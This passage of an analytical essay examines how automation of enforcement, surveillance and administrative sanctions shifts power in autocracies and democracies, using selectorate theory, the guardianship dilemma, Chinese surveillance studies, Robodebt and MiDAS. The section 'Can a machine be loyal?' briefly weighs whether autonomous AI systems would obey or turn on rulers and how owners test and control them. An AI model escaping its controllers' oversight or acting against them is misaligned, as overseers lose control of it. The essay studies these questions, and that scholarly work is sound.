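A bigger problem for applying the theory to automation is that its measures are crude. In the book's data, W takes only five values and S takes three, so researchers can't use them to compare a dictator who needs 1,000 people with one who needs 100. W and W/S also have a correlation of 0.99, which makes it impossible to tell whether a coalition shrank alone or together with its selectorate. In the simplified model, that difference determines whether the leader gains anything. Gallagher and Hanson's more basic objection, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, is that many autocracies have no working institutions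 that settle who chooses the next leader, which leaves it unclear who belongs to S or W.

Félix, Duarte and colleagues, in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, add that nobody has yet combined the evidence on AI and autocracy into a full theory. They also object that most models of autocracy ignore how little a dictator, his supporters and his opponents know. In the simplified model, every member knows the budget and the odds, but a real general may not know whether the ruler could manage without him. A ruler who has bought an automated system may not know either until a crisis comes.

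### Are the enforcers in the coalition?

According to one argument, automation shrinks the coalition (W) that a ruler depends on. He needs generals, police chiefs and heads of intelligence because they command the people who do the enforcing. If software can direct the force and machines can carry out its orders, he no longer needs these commanders, so W falls and he can keep more for himself and spend less on everybody else. Forethought's warning that AI could end a head of state's reliance on human supporters is a version of this argument.

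But most enforcers were never in the coalition. A private in the riot police has no say in who leads the country, although he and his colleagues can form a blocking group even if none of them is in W. Coalition members matter because their support helps decide who holds office. A party boss or a banker may be in W without ever giving an order to a policeman. Some people, such as the commander of the presidential guard, are both enforcers and coalition members.

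In selectorate theory, replacing the riot police with machines would leave W, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, unchanged. The generals and party bosses would be as essential as before, and the ruler would have as much reason to fear them. But putting down protests by the disenfranchised would cost him less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* extends the theory to cover revolutions. A leader facing a revolution can restrict the public goods that help people organise, such as freedom of assembly, or appease the public by providing more of them. His choice depends partly on where his money comes from. Governments that live on oil or foreign aid are more inclined to restrict, because they need little work from citizens. Cheap automated policing would probably push a ruler the same way.

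Replacing the generals would shrink the ruler's coalition (W), but it could also bring new people into it. Suppose a ruler who depended on 1,000 officers from a pool of 100,000 now depends on 100 engineers from a pool of 200 with the right skills. The coalition is a tenth of its former size, but W/S has risen from 0.01 to 0.5. In the simplified model, his spending on the coalition rises from 10% of the budget to 18%, and each engineer receives about eighteen times what an officer did. He could reduce this spending by training more engineers, if he has the time and trusts the trainees.

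Chip suppliers and financiers can be essential without belonging to the selectorate. A foreign company that makes the processors for a ruler's drones isn't seeking a post in his government, so he can't threaten to withhold one. It may also have to obey its own country's export rules. A lender who pays for the data centres can refuse to renew a loan, much as the German central bank refused to release money to Kapp.

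Veitch (2025), a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that such dependence is already changing democratic states. He cites the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, who said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Such an ambition doesn't by itself give a company a veto, since a government can sue, regulate or take over a domestic supplier.

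### The guardianship dilemma

A general can desert to a challenger or, worse for the ruler, become the challenger himself. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Egorov and Sonin cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002. This share is much larger than the third that Croissant and colleagues cite because Svolik's count leaves out rulers who lost power in other ways.

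*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) models a ruler who chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Afterwards, whoever is in charge has to face a threat from outside the government, such as an invasion or a popular revolt. A general who seizes power inherits that threat, so he may decide that a coup is not worthwhile.

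In their graphs, being ruler is worth 1, being a loyal general is worth 0.25, and attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by 0.3. If the ruler's personal guard has a strength of 1 and the army a strength of 4, a coup succeeds four times in five. Against an outside threat with a strength of 1, the army also wins four times in five. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 to the general and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so he attacks the ruler. If the threat has a strength of 4, the army defeats it only half the time. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1 and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the same general stays loyal.

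A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by limiting the army's strength. Against a threat of 1, the general stays loyal as long as the army's strength is below about 2.2, but an army of that size defeats the threat only 69% of the time. The danger arises when the general knows how serious the threat is and the ruler does not. If the ruler expects a threat of 4 and builds an army of 4, and the threat turns out to be 1, the general will attempt a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from this difference in knowledge, and that a strong army facing an obvious danger is fairly safe for the ruler. They cite studies that found fewer coups during wars and crises. But this finding has other explanations, such as the difficulty of plotting while the army is at the front.

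An automated force could ease the dilemma, because a drone has no ambition to govern and a ruler with direct access to the sensors and analysis might know as much about the threat as the generals do. But the technicians who keep the force running could take the generals' place in the model.

A coup might also be easier for an administrator who controls a whole fleet, because they may need nobody else. McMahon and Slantchev note that a plotter in an ordinary army must recruit others in secret and win over or neutralise the units outside the plot. In their formula, a commander with a force of strength 4 stays loyal only if the outside threat is at least 3.3 when the cost of a coup is 0.3, and at least 18 when the cost is 0.1. Nobody could measure these quantities in a real army, so only the direction of the change is very informative.

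The model also assumes that every general wants to rule, but an engineer is less likely to want that. An engineer who captured the drones would have no party, regiment or public following, and he might be unable to govern even if nobody could remove him by force. He would be more dangerous as the partner of someone who had a following but no drones.

Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, describes another kind of disloyalty, in which the army fails to defend the ruler against an uprising. He argues that rulers fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the old one. Technicians would be in much the same position, because a new government would want the same drones working and would probably keep the people who knew how to maintain them. Unless the ruler had visibly involved them in his crimes, they could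 wait out the crisis at little risk.

Rulers have often reduced such dangers by appointing loyal people of modest ability. Egorov and Sonin discuss models in which this is the rational choice, because a more competent subordinate is more likely to betray his master. McMahon and Slantchev think a ruler does better to choose the ablest general from a privileged group that gains from the regime, and to keep him short of weapons if necessary. Automation strengthens their argument, because a ruler can leave an incompetent relative in command of a regiment for years but needs skilled people to repair targeting software.

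### Can a machine be loyal?

So far the machines have done what their controllers wanted. Veitch doubts that authoritarian rulers can count on this once AI systems act with real autonomy, and he expects such systems to make these regimes less secure in the long run. States keep people in line by threatening punishment, but they cannot imprison a software agent or frighten it into confessing. They also cannot inspire it with honour, sacrifice or love of the party. An agent can imitate these attitudes, but Veitch does not consider such "machine loyalty" to be loyalty. He adds that software can move across borders and copy itself, and that foreign hackers can reach it.

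Veitch's argument about feelings proves less than he suggests. McMahon and Slantchev define loyalty by behaviour, so a general who doesn't attempt a coup is loyal, whatever he thinks of the ruler. A ruler has no reason to mind that his drones lack patriotism if they fly where he sends them. Their indifference to reward can even help him, because a challenger in the selectorate model wins supporters by outbidding the leader, and drones can't be bribed. Veitch's point about punishment is also weaker than it looks, because the owner of a disobedient system can switch it off, retrain it or restore an earlier version. He can also test a copy in a thousand staged coups before he deploys it, which he can't do with a general.

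The more serious difficulty is that a system may pass every rehearsal and still behave unexpectedly in a real crisis, which is unlike any rehearsal. If the whole force runs the same software, every machine will make the same mistake, whereas human guards usually waver a few at a time. An intruder who finds one weakness may also gain control of every machine at once. Veitch offers no cases of an autonomous system turning on an authoritarian government. His argument applies to systems with enough freedom of action to replace a police chief or a general, which a ruler needs if he wants to shrink the coalition. It has little bearing on simpler equipment such as a plate reader or a drone that flies to fixed coordinates.

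### Mass armies and the vote

In the simplified model, leaders with broad coalitions saved the most, so automation's effect on democracies may matter more than its effect on dictatorships. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews explanations for the rise of modern democracy and asks how many would still hold under automation. One explanation is based on the need for soldiers. Governments that fought large wars had to persuade great numbers of people to risk their lives, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Conscripts had little reason to trust a promise of future benefits if the government could withdraw it after victory. The vote made the promise credible by giving them a way to defend it. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers asked for the vote in return.

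Von Knebel argues that if drones and other automated weapons do most of the fighting, governments will no longer need to compensate the population for military service, removing one of the original reasons for sharing power. Better surveillance would also make revolts easier to prevent. He thinks military automation could help end democracy, but treats it as a lesser cause than the automation of ordinary work and the inequality that might follow. He expects armed forces to need people for some time, and notes that governments would still need taxes. Autonomous weapons might also spread to rebels and other armed groups, giving governments a new reason to appease the public.

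His evidence comes from a literature review, and he acknowledges that the history of democracy is short and offers few cases. Some of them fit the military explanation badly. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany conscripted millions of people without allowing them free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was at peace and had no plans to conscript them. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, yet neither then took the vote away from anybody. Von Knebel could reply that both still had to recruit volunteers, so neither case shows what happens when a government needs hardly any soldiers.

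Selectorate theory suggests why voting rights survived the end of conscription. Election law sets the size of the winning coalition in a democracy, and needing fewer soldiers doesn't reduce the number of votes a candidate must win. A leader who wants a smaller coalition has to cancel elections, rig them or ignore the result, and he then needs officials, police and soldiers to go along. An automated force would help him most at that point, if he already controlled it.

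Automating ordinary work could remove the public's other source of bargaining power. Von Knebel compares a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour with the Gulf monarchies, where oil pays for public services and the public has little control over the state. He thinks such autocracies might be the most stable of all, because their rulers could buy popular support as well as suppress dissent. Citizens might live comfortably for as long as the ruler chose to pay, but they could not make him continue by striking, refusing to pay taxes or refusing to serve.

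## How far has surveillance been automated?

Watching a population used to take a large part of it. By 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one for every 160 people, according to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*. They also cite estimates of between 500,000 and two million informers, the higher of which is one person in eight. Historians who work from the Stasi's own files usually count about 189,000 active informers in 1989, or one for every 85 people. Any of these employees or informers could weaken an order to watch somebody. An informer could leave out a remark that would have ruined a neighbour, and a case officer could file a report and do nothing.

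China has the world's largest camera network. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, puts it at 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens. The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* gives about 200 million in public spaces, so Weber's figure may include cameras in shops and homes. But Weber also quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who writes that the Communist Party still relies on millions of informers and that the system could not function without them. Pei has estimated their number at around 1% of the population, close to the lower estimate of the Stasi's share.

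The labor needed to watch one particular person has fallen much further. A secret police force that follows a suspect around the clock with teams of four in three shifts needs twelve officers. With access to cameras and phone records, one officer might reconstruct the suspect's last month in an afternoon.

### From the camera to the alarm

Surveillance starts with collecting information, which China has partly automated. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began in 1998, put identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. Police still inspect internet cafés to make sure staff record customers' cards properly. China also pays "grid workers", who each watch an assigned neighbourhood and upload reports through an app. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes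 a Huawei patent for software that helps grid workers, without replacing them, by working out exactly where they took a photograph.

The system then has to identify the people it has recorded. Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and reports a match if that list is close enough to the one for a stored photograph. Number plates are easier, because the software only has to read the characters and look them up. A phone identifies itself to the network, so the operator can locate it without a camera, although this shows only where the phone is. Gait recognition compares body shape and the rhythm of walking, so it can work from behind or when a mask hides the face. But it needs recordings of the person walking, and governments have far fewer of these than passport photographs. Software does nearly all of this work, and an officer usually gets involved after the match,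 to compare the two pictures or to stop the person and ask for a name.

Linking records makes an identification useful. The Golden Shield databases connect each resident's photograph, address and household to a list of people the police consider a threat to stability. If a blacklisted petitioner, someone who takes a grievance to higher authorities, books a ticket to Beijing, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. The Stasi would have needed an informer in the ticket office to learn of the booking. People still decide who goes on the list, and engineers and officials have to make the databases work together. Weber notes that police software is often incompatible with the software of other services, even within one city.

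Surveillance systems that combine records can flag people whom nobody has yet suspected. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines medical, utility, location and phone data on Uyghurs in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules determined whom to detain. A patent from a university in Chongqing describes a similar system for petitioners, though the police may never use it. According to China Media Project, it would rate people as high risk if they posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had no steady job for over a year, or stayed indoors for a week. With either system, officers would still have to detain people in person.

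Language models now do some of the reading and listening that surveillance requires. The Stasi could record more telephone calls than it could use, because somebody had to play each tape and type it out. Software can transcribe a call, summarise it and pick out a complaint that contains no forbidden word, which a keyword filter would miss. Weber writes that the latest models let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. Guizhou Normal University has proposed using OpenAI's models to predict unrest from reports about people's personality and emotional state. An officer still has to query these systems and decide what to do with the results.

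In March 2025 Lenovo, a Chinese computer company, introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities. Weber writes that people there set the goals and approve the crucial decisions, but he expects their role to shrink. Much of his article is a forecast, including a scenario in which software bars protesters from public transport and assigns them community service. The police's maxim is "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

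### Britain and the United States

Sania and colleagues report that thirteen British police forces use vans with live face recognition, under a patchwork of recommendations because no law deals specifically with the technology. Cameras on the van scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone who matches. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned about 3.1 million faces in 203 deployments. The system raised 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and officers made 962 arrests, about five per deployment. Some of the other alerts concerned people the police only wanted to check, such as sex offenders under court conditions. The figures don't measure how many people on the watchlist the system missed.

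These vans probably save detectives a lot of searching, but they need a crew and officers nearby. Sania and colleagues cite auditors from the University of Essex, who found that operators had wide discretion to decide when using the technology was proportionate. So an officer who doubts a match or considers the offence trivial can still let the person walk on.

In the United States, private organizations collect much of the surveillance data. The company Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations. Police can compare the plates with national databases, some of them out of date. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies get around state laws that restrict their access. Flock requires police to record a reason for each search, but many officers enter reasons too vague for an auditor to tell whether the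 search was proper.

Linked databases also help immigration enforcement. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials. Its acting commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned within days, but the agreement stood. Immigration officials asked about 1.28 million people, and in August the tax agency supplied about 47,000 addresses, less than 4% of the request. A federal judge blocked further sharing in November. Mismatched records and the court order therefore limited the transfer more than Krause's resignation did.

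### Protest and police numbers in China

Most of the statistical evidence on whether surveillance prevents protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined government purchasing records with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. It first tested whether unrest leads police to buy face recognition. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' contracts with face-recognition firms rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both, the paper repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted by local weather, and found an effect nearly twice as large.

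Testing whether face recognition then reduces unrest is harder, because the places with the most unrest buy the most face recognition. A simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition. An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was about half when police had also bought more cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. Purchases of face recognition by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result reflects better-run local government in general.

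The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the basic version of the model, the plausible range is from almost zero to about a half. The measure of purchases is also rough, because the list of face-recognition firms includes hardware makers, and a police contract with a listed firm may have been for something other than face recognition.

Police hiring fell in the year after a force bought face recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs instead of going on patrol. This is the best evidence that automated surveillance replaces some enforcers, but fewer recruits do not necessarily mean a smaller police force. The shift to desk jobs also suggests that a ruler who buys these systems comes to depend less on patrol officers and more on analysts.

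Xu studied an earlier generation of technology, the Golden Shield. About 40 prefectures had finished its first phase by 2005, and the rest finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups and found that counties in the early prefectures went on to spend between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the method. These budgets left out the surveillance system itself, which the central government mostly paid for. Xu did not count staff, but the extra money is more consistent with additional work for the police, such as stopping petitioners when the system reports their train tickets, than with savings.

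The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Pilot counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others, or only one extra prisoner per county every ten years. Xu describes this as almost a doubling because the average was 0.13 a year. The difference had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the dissidents they could find or the rest had learned to hide. Welfare spending also grew more slowly in the counties that got the first phase early. Xu argues that a government that can find its most determined opponents will arrest them, and then has less need to buy off everybody else.

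*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper of August 2026, supports the distinction between cameras and face recognition. Researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their positions with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres, in the most heavily watched places, and may have pushed some of it a few streets away. The city-level result is a correlation, and could arise if quieter cities bought more of the technology. The paper's summary gives no staff figures.

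### The calibration problem

Cameras and face recognition work best when the police already know whom they want. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that using prediction to find unknown opponents is much harder. A system that does this has to give everyone a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people.

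In a population of ten million with 1,000 protest organisers, a system that flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would flag 990 organisers and 99,990 other people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be an organiser. The table shows possible results at other thresholds, and how many officers the police would need for a year if each worked 220 days and spent one day on each person flagged.

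| Alarm threshold | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged | Officers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 999 | 499,950 | 0.2% | 2,277 |
| Low | 990 | 99,990 | 1% | 459 |
| High | 700 | 9,999 | 6.5% | 49 |
| Very high | 300 | 1,000 | 23% | 6 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect alerts to pile up faster than human analysts can check them. The table suggests that a determined government could employ enough analysts to keep up. At the Stasi's ratio of one employee for every 160 people, a country of ten million would have 62,500 secret policemen, far more than even the lowest threshold requires. The workload would be heavier if the system flagged different people every month, or if a proper investigation took weeks.

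Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", but a government can reduce false alarms by searching a smaller group. If it starts with 5,000 contacts of known activists, 200 of whom are organisers, the same system flags 198 organisers and 48 other people, so about four in five of those flagged are organisers. They treat identifying a known suspect and searching a whole population as different in kind, but police who trace contacts are doing something in between.

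The harm from false alarms also depends on how much the ruler cares about innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that wrongful punishment creates grievances and eventually forces the government to loosen its controls. Their main example is the phone-based health code that China used during the Covid pandemic, which could confine people to their homes by turning red. After protests in several cities in November 2022, Beijing abruptly relaxed the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that economic strain was also mounting, so the protests may not have been decisive. The code also wasn't designed to predict dissent. In Xinjiang, officials have used crude criteria to detain people on a huge scale without a comparable reversal.

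Local officials can also distort the system. In Henan province in 2022, they reportedly turned the health codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to suppress alerts when their superiors want calm and to inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. Weber expects less distortion, because live camera feeds let leaders in Beijing see a riot that a local official would have played down. He cites two systems that share data across provincial borders and together cover about a fifth of China's population. Reports from Tibet still pass through layers of officials, who can leave things out.

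A government that fails to prevent a protest still needs people to suppress it. Iran installed cameras that use AI to detect women who break its dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

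## How far have fines, benefits and other administrative decisions been automated?

After surveillance software finds that someone has broken a rule, a person or a computer must still decide on the sanction. Some governments began letting computers decide routine fines and benefits decades ago. By 2002, a Dutch driver could be caught by a speed camera, receive a fine and pay it without any official judging the case.

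### Who can be lenient

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines changed in three stages. At first they were street-level bureaucracies, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public services whose staff deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion. The officials who awarded student grants knew most of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They could be generous but also arbitrary. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. In another case, officials thought a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

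The department began to use computers in the mid-1960s. To print decisions automatically, it had to sort them into standard categories, which required asking every student for the same information. By the early 1980s, officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in the students' forms, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected.

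In the third stage, the system-level bureaucracy, students enter their own data and the clerks' jobs disappear too. The agency keeps the people who design and link its systems, the managers, and a few staff who answer questions and handle objections.

Leniency became harder at each stage. A street-level official could be lenient on the spot and for any reason, while a screen-level official had to reject the computer's proposal. In a system-level agency, a student can receive leniency only if the rules already contain an exception or an official upholds an objection. Bovens and Zouridis therefore recommend hardship clauses, which let citizens ask for an exception when the standard rules produce a plainly unjust result.

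Much of the discretion moved to the system designers, who decide how to turn vague legal terms into precise instructions. For example, the designers of the Dutch student finance system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Designers can also spare people penalties by accident. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that its software could not impose fraud penalties on some claims for pandemic benefits because nobody had programmed it to.

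A designer who disagrees with a rule could use the same power deliberately, and would spare far more people than a lenient official. This leniency would also be harder to hide, because a penalty missing from every case is likely to turn up in an audit, as one did in Michigan, while a patrol officer who lets a driver off with a warning may leave no record.

Software can readily apply a law in the form "if the speed exceeds the limit by 15 km/h, the fine is this much", but not one that requires an official to weigh several interests. Bovens and Zouridis also found that automation suits large, centralised agencies with thousands of similar cases. They left open whether automation would reach policing, teaching or nursing.

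### A speeding fine from camera to collection

Until 1990, a speeding case in the Netherlands could pass through several officials, each of whom could be lenient to the driver. That year a new law moved most traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and a new information system linked the police to a central collection agency. The table compares the old procedure with the one that Bovens and Zouridis described in 2002.

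| Step | Before 1990 | By 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing the car | A patrol officer stops the driver | A camera photographs the number plate |
| Deciding | The officer gives a reprimand or writes a ticket | Police clerks enter the data, and the collection agency's computer issues a fixed fine |
| Pursuing a driver who does not pay | A prosecutor proposes another sum or drops the case, and a judge may then impose a fine | The computer sends further demands, while clerks check addresses and handle payments that it cannot process |
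| Considering the circumstances | The officer, the prosecutor and the judge can all do so | A prosecutor looks at the case if the driver appeals |

People still acted at several points in the new process. The police chose where to put the camera, and a clerk could have left out a plate. But nobody judged the offence unless the driver appealed, and few did. At first the collection agency didn't print its telephone number on the fines.

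The new law mattered as much as the computers. Prosecutors had once been able to reduce a fine if a speed sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this. Automation also ended some leniency that nobody had planned. Under the old system, not much usually happened to drivers who ignored the officer, the prosecutor and the judge, because the police rarely went to anyone's door to collect.

### Collecting without a bailiff

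A bailiff who visits a debtor's home can see how the family lives, agree to instalments or report that there is nothing worth taking. He can also refuse to go. An agency doesn't need a bailiff if it can order an employer to deduct a sum from the debtor's wages each month, order a bank to transfer the balance of an account, or keep a tax refund that the government already holds. Dutch law lets the collection agency recover traffic fines from wages, benefits and bank accounts without first obtaining a writ.

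Employers and banks could refuse to make a deduction, as a bailiff could refuse to collect, but they would be breaking the law for the sake of one employee or a stranger, and many of them do this work with payroll or banking software. Someone who disputes a debt can close the door to a bailiff and argue, but after a deduction he has to get his money back. The change from bailiffs to deductions resembles moving a reviewer from in the loop to on the loop, because the sanction now goes ahead if nobody does anything.

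This method works only on people with traceable income. Someone still has to visit a debtor who lives on cash and expects no tax refund. Many countries also protect a minimum income from deductions, but an automated system can enforce that limit only if it has data on the debtor's earnings and dependants.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and used automation to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. Claimants had reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held only their annual income. When a claimant didn't supply old payslips to explain a discrepancy, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year.

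Suppose a man earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The system divides his 13,000 dollars by 26 fortnights, calculates that he earned 500 dollars in each one, and bills him for a debt he doesn't owe.

Staff had previously checked such discrepancies one by one. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to up to 20,000 a week. The government used averaged income to demand about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and collected A$751 million of it.

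Officials did object to the scheme. In 2014, before it started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was not consistent with the law, but the government went ahead without changing it. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, wrote to the head of her department that it was demanding money people did not owe, but the scheme continued. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it did not apply his reasoning to other people's cases.

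Under the old procedure, Taylor could have declined to raise any debt she thought was false. Once the system raised debts automatically, she could only complain. Some senior officials also helped keep the scheme going. In 2024, the public service commission found that a former department head had misrepresented legal advice and delayed telling the minister that averaging was unlawful.

A court challenge ended Australia's Robodebt scheme. The government had taken a tax refund of about A$1,700 from Deanna Amato, a local government worker, to pay an alleged debt, and she challenged it in the Federal Court. In September 2019, while her case was pending, the government's chief legal adviser concluded that income averaging was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November and conceded the case days later. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, long after refunds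 had begun.

### MiDAS

For 22 months, Michigan's unemployment agency let a software system called MiDAS decide which claimants had committed fraud. Government Technology, an American trade publication, dates this period from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. MiDAS also examined claims from as far back as 2007. State law allowed penalties of four times the overpayment, and the agency could take them from wages and tax refunds.

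According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and the state's partial review found that 93% of the findings it examined were wrong. The agency has acknowledged that the software falsely accused about 20,000 people.

The agency then reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. It had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 (47.5%), according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement may have halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases might also have differed in other ways. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, the same kind of mistake that Australia made with annual income.

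Bovens and Zouridis cite research that may help explain why the staff missed so many errors. Decisions were better when software fully supported them, and most mistakes occurred when its support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily.

There is little public evidence that Michigan's staff resisted, and the agency needed nobody's approval for the fully automatic rulings. Outside pressure came from lawyers for several claimants, who sued in federal court in April 2015, and from a local television station, FOX 17, which had been broadcasting stories about wrongly accused people (*New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). The agency ended automatic rulings in August 2015. Eight months later, an audit criticised it for failing to explain properly why it had accused people, and a congressman demanded a full review after that. The audit and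 the congressman's demand therefore affected the refunds more than the decision to stop.

An agency can put people back into such a process, as Michigan later did. Between January 2020 and December 2022 the state recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the news site of a free-market think tank. But it also had 2.1 million fraud investigations in that period and closed many of them with the help of rules in MiDAS.

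### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Human officials made many of the worst decisions in the Dutch affair. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the tax administration treated many parents who received childcare allowance as fraudsters. If a parent couldn't document paying a small part of the childcare cost, officials reclaimed the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims, some of whom lost their homes or jobs.

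From 2013 a risk model helped to choose which applications officials checked, and it treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials reviewed the high-scoring cases by hand, but this gave parents little protection because officials couldn't see why a case had scored highly. They also believed that the law required them to reclaim the whole benefit, and the Netherlands' highest administrative court agreed with them until October 2019.

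In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the benefits department, wrote that the department had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the memo, which became public only in 2020. The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pressing their cases, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws investigated, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly demanded documents. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Palmen joined the government in 2024 as the minister responsible for compensating the parents.

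Palmen would have achieved little by refusing alone, because her colleagues were willing to carry on. If many caseworkers had refused, the reclaims might have stopped within weeks, since the department couldn't have issued them all without staff.

### Off-site enforcement in China

In China, "off-site enforcement" means that cameras and sensors record a violation and the authorities impose the penalty without sending an officer. *交警非现场执法的规范构建*, an article by Tsinghua University law professor Yu Lingyun on the rules for such traffic policing, divides the process into two stages. Devices first photograph the violation and store the evidence. For a warning or a fine of up to 200 yuan (about 28 dollars), the driver can then deal with the case in an app or on a self-service platform. Yu notes that lawyers call this second stage an automated penalty because the driver interacts only with a machine.

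One of the most detailed accounts of such a system is *财政项目支出绩效评价报告* (2026), an evaluation of Shanghai's traffic cameras that the city's finance bureau commissioned from an outside firm. By February 2026 the city's traffic police had cameras at 5,455 sites, not counting those of the district police. The cameras detect 33 kinds of violation, including some that involve noise or headlights. More than eight million vehicles use the city's roads on a normal day, and the police say they want technology to reduce the need for officers.

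People still review the photographs, and in 2025 the police entered only 61.25% of the captured violations into the system. This suggests the review is more than nominal, although many of the rejected photographs may simply have been unclear. The reviewers also have a reason not to reject too many, because the evaluators expect the accepted share to stay above 60% and rise every year.

Drivers had dealt with 84.48% of the recorded violations. Many probably had to, because car owners in China must clear outstanding violations before their car's regular inspection. The government therefore collects most of the fines without visiting anyone.

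The police depend on a few companies to keep the system running. In 2025 two contractors maintained the 1,931 sets of equipment that were out of warranty, and one telecoms company, China Unicom, carried the data from the roadside. The maintenance contracts required an average of 90% of the equipment to be working over the year, and one contractor fell slightly short in February and September. If either contractor stopped work, the city could probably hire one of the other firms that install the cameras.

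Other city departments have adopted the method. The Shanghai urban management bureau's *上海市城市管理领域非现场执法工作规定* (2023) allows off-site enforcement against frequent violations that are visible and easy to judge, such as shops spreading onto the pavement, lorries carrying uncovered sand, and building sites working illegally at night. The bureau rewrote its 2020 trial rules because a new penalty law required clearer procedures for notifying people and collecting evidence.

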